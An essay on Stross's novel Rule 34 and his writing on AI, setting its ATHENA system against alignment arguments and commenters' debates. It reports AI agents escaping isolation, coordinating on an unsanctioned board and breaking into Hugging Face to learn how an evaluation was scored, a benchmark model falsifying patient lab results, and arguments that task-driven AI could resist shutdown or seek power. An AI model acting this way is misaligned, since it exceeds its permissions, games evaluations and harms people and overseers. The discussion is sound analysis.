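Writers on AI alignment seem to have made very little use of the novel, although researchers now test real models in situations that resemble ATHENA's. The fullest discussion of ATHENA is probably still Farrell's essay of March 2012, with the comments under it. The essay is about political power, and Farrell wrote it to recommend the book to people choosing nominees for the Hugo Awards, a major science fiction prize. Nexon, the political scientist who commented on it, assigned his undergraduates a different Stross novel, *Halting State*.

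ATHENA hasn't become a stock example in writing on AI alignment, as the paperclip maximizer has. Some alignment writers may well have cited *Rule 34*, since a passing reference to a novel is easy to miss. They could also draw on other novels with a similar theme, such as Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* and Robert Harris's *The Fear Index*, both of which Farrell's readers quickly named. ATHENA illustrates several alignment arguments well, but that isn't evidence that it influenced them.

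People who argue about advanced AI paid less attention to the novel than to "Three arguments against the singularity", an essay Stross published about two weeks before it.

### The case against superintelligent AI

Stross wrote *Three arguments against the singularity* (CodeProject) because readers of his earlier novel *Accelerando* kept emailing him, assuming he believed in the singularity. His short answer is "Santa Claus doesn't exist." In his longer answer, he admits that he can't prove that a human-level AI won't rapidly improve itself into something godlike, and he offers only guesses about the odds.

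Stross assumes that superintelligent AI would have to come by way of human-equivalent AI, and he thinks human-equivalent AI is unlikely. Human intelligence grew out of human bodies and lasted because it helped people survive. Such intelligence is of little use to a machine, or to people who buy one to do work. They will want it to recognise their needs, but they will leave out sleep, laziness, emotional instability and "motivations of its own". He adds that societies might restrict research on borderline conscious software, as they restrict research on human embryos. He expects people to end up with machines that have "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

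One commenter replied that this covers only AI built on a human template and leaves open whether self-improving AI is possible in general. The commenter suspected self-improvement would be very hard, because a system would have to make itself much cleverer without breaking itself and without a model to copy. Stross agreed, and thought evolution might have fitted the human brain so closely to running a primate's body that it would be hard to modify. He also expected a new human-equivalent AI to spend its first months making noise and "trying to eat its left foot", like a baby.

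Simon, the commenter who said he would build a self-regarding AI, added that he could name half a dozen others who would do it tomorrow. His point is that even if most customers don't want such an AI, as Stross argues, a few people who do are enough to get one built. Most of these people can't afford to build one of the largest models from scratch, but they can modify a model that somebody else has released.

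The economist Robin Hanson also criticized the essay, even though Stross had just linked to a post in which Hanson gave his own reasons for doubting a singularity. In *Stross on Singularity*, Hanson (2011) called the essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He thought most thoughtful believers in the singularity would already agree that designers will try to make AI helpful and free of human failings. Their disagreements, which the essay barely addresses, are about when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve, whether the growth will happen in one place and how fast the world economy will grow as a result.

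A reader of Hanson's post asked how the builders of a superhuman AI would guarantee that its agenda matched humanity's well-being. This is the alignment problem, and Stross mostly avoids it by assuming that builders will get the machine they set out to build. Another reader quoted a comment in which Stross said he wasn't convinced that the singularity would never happen but was "deathly tired" of its cheerleaders, which is a weaker position than his title suggests.

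A reply published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, proposed a vision of the singularity that brings people back into it. The science fiction writer Ramez Naam later wrote a guest post for Stross's blog that, like the essay, argued from what people have reason to build. In an updated version, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam says that a lack of incentives means "very little strong AI work is happening". Matt, a commenter on Farrell's essay, had made much the same point about conversation. He thought nobody would pay for a machine that could chat when there were already a billion people to chat with for free.

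### The agents of 2026

The incentives turned out to be much stronger than Stross, Naam or Matt expected. Companies have spent enormous sums on models that hold open-ended conversations and agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. *August 2026 AI links* (2026), a personal page of quotations, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity".

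Stross was right about what customers want. They pay for agents that write software and answer email, and no company advertises an agent with motives of its own. But he treated motives as a feature that designers could leave out. To finish a long task, an agent has to keep track of its goal, plan towards it and find ways around obstacles. This can look a lot like having a motive, and it can lead to actions that nobody requested. For example, one of the models in Li and colleagues' benchmark overwrote patients' lab results to meet an enrolment target.

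A much larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, described the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

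An essay quoted in *August 2026 AI links*, "No Malice In It, No Mind In It Either", describes the break-in as millions of blind shoves against doors, one of which happened to open. "Blind" seems inaccurate, because hundreds of agents were sharing information on a message board. The claim that there was no malice is more plausible, since an agent trying to get a good score has a reason to find out how the scoring works, even without ill will toward the company whose computers it has entered.

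Simon had imagined somebody deliberately building an AI with its own aims, but that wasn't necessary in this case. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking skills, and the agents used those skills on a target outside the test.

### Obedience and harm

Stross's essay and his novel are hard to reconcile on this point. In the essay, he discusses the danger of a machine that turns on its owners, which ATHENA never does. It keeps doing its task, and people die because of how it does so.

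The essay contains part of the explanation, because Stross wants machines that understand hints. Such a machine has to fill in the details itself, and ATHENA's choice of method is one of those details. The better the machine gets at working without instructions, the more of these choices it makes before a human looks at any of them.

A possible defence of Stross is that his essay estimates what will probably happen, whereas his crime novel needed a crime, and ATHENA only had to be possible. This defence shows that he didn't contradict himself, but it doesn't justify his conclusion that people are at risk only if they are self-destructive. As far as reviewers describe them, ATHENA's builders did not want to destroy themselves or anyone else, yet the system killed the spammers.

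### Corporations as slow AIs

Six years later, Stross himself gave a better argument against the essay in *Dude, you broke the future!* (2017), a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He still saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming soon, or that many people wanted it, but he did expect "self-optimizing tools that defy human comprehension". He used the history of corporations, which he called "slow AIs", to predict how these tools would behave.

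Corporations are artificial, the law treats them as persons, and they pursue goals. They replace their employees as a body replaces its cells, and can remove even a chief executive who damages the business. Each has an overt goal, such as making electric cars or beer, but all must also bring in revenue, because those that fail to do so go bankrupt or are taken over by a competitor. Stross calls this instrumental convergence, a term from AI alignment for the tendency of systems with different final goals to seek the same means.

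The same reasoning applies to the obedient machines of the 2011 essay. A brewery doesn't need a sense of self to seek money. Leaving out a self would remove one source of trouble, but an AI with no motives of its own could still seek more computing power, or try to make itself more intelligent, because that would help with the task its owner gave it. It could resist being switched off for the same reason.

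His main example of harm is the car. He says car makers, together with the oil, road-building and insurance industries, form a system that kills about one and a quarter million people a year as "side-effects of its drive to sell you a new car". The comparison with ATHENA is imperfect, because road deaths don't help anyone sell cars, while killing spammers reduces spam. Car makers also have regulators, which ATHENA does not. Stross credits regulation with seat belts and crumple zones, but says it fails when industries capture their regulators, who often come from the companies they oversee, or when technology outruns the rules. For instance, when the European Union's rule on cookie notices appeared in 2011, websites already had other ways to track people.

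A commenter in MetaFilter's discussion of Stross's talk *Dude you broke the future* objected that corporations, unlike a paperclip maximizer, operate among other corporations, customers and governments, and can adapt to them. Stross had granted some of this in the talk, saying that corporations have several agendas at once. ATHENA falls somewhere between a corporation and a paperclip maximizer. It pays close attention to how people react, but apparently only to predict and steer them, so their objections don't change its goals.

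According to Boing Boing, Stross also thinks that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fears of the businesses they nominally command. This may be true of some of them, but it doesn't make the fear mistaken. It could be a reason to take the fear seriously, since Stross thinks the businesses really do behave like runaway AI.

The talk's closing scenario is the part closest to *Rule 34*. Stross imagines a phone game that uses social media and location data to find members of a hated group. For months it trains its players to work in teams and obey instructions, while feeding them propaganda describing their future targets as vermin. Then it starts rewarding them for violence. Stross says the developer is "just a paperclip maximizer doing what it does".

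A commenter asked what corporation would want its users to attack people, and argued that the developers would have to be Nazis already. Another suggested arms manufacturers and prison owners. The first commenter had found a gap in Stross's argument, because Stross describes the targets as whoever the developer hates and then says that the developer is only maximizing something. ATHENA better illustrates what Stross seems to have meant, because its objective doesn't mention violence and it uses violent people only because they are useful. The similarity may not be a coincidence, since Stross told another commenter that he had been writing about slow AIs since 2010, when he was starting on *Rule 34*.

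Stross's recent statements are mostly about hype. In a December 2025 post on his blog, *Charlie's Diary*, he wrote that "today's LLMs are not intelligent" but are very good at producing plausible arguments. He speculated that executives are unusually easy for language models to fool, because much of a chief executive's job is to judge between arguments. He cited a survey in which 87% of executives used AI at work, compared with 27% of employees, and a study in which programmers worked 19% slower with AI tools although they believed they were faster. The second figure describes older tools and is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

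*August 2026 AI links* quotes a post by Stross on why he doesn't write with AI, in which he says he sees "no reason to credit LLMs with sentience". He argues that people evolved to look for intentions behind what happens around them, so when they read text they expect a mind to have produced it. He may be right about sentience, but this gives little reassurance about safety, because he has described the AI in *Rule 34* as non-sentient too.

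### Farrell's political reading

Farrell is more concerned with who governs once ATHENA exists than with whether it obeys its makers. His essay, "Nudge Science Fiction II", follows one on the novelist Ken MacLeod. He thinks MacLeod and Stross are both responding to libertarian paternalism, the idea that authorities should steer people towards good choices without forbidding bad ones. In his view, Stross is more interested in what happens when data-mining and AI take over such methods than in how states might use them. Governments had lost control of decentralised networks in *Halting State*, but in *Rule 34*, Farrell writes, something else has control, "and that something is not human".

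This differs from how corporations gain power in Stross's talk. A company that wants a friendlier regulator has to lobby, bribe or get one of its own people appointed, and journalists can sometimes find out. ATHENA can predict how detectives will respond to a body or a clue, so it can get them to do its work through their ordinary procedures, without persuading them of anything. Rules on conflicts of interest wouldn't help, because the officers have no conflict of interest.

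Farrell doubts that anyone will achieve manipulation this precise, and reads the novel more as a comment on existing society than as a prediction. Bruce Cohen, a commenter, was less sure. He pointed to affective computing, a field that the MIT researcher Rosalind Picard leads. In this field, computers detect people's emotions from their voices, faces and choice of words, and can also be designed to influence those emotions. The technology has good uses in teaching and therapy, but marketing companies were paying for some of the research.

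Watson Ladd asked why automated manipulation should be worse than the human kind. Confidence tricksters have always existed, and he found it hard to imagine a machine doing anything as evil as the man who, in a story he had just heard, paid a king to allow a genocide. The best answer is probably that a trickster can work on only a few people at a time, while Czybik and colleagues' phishing system could cheaply write to thousands. But those emails only had to get people to click on a link, which is far easier than getting them to take part in a murder.
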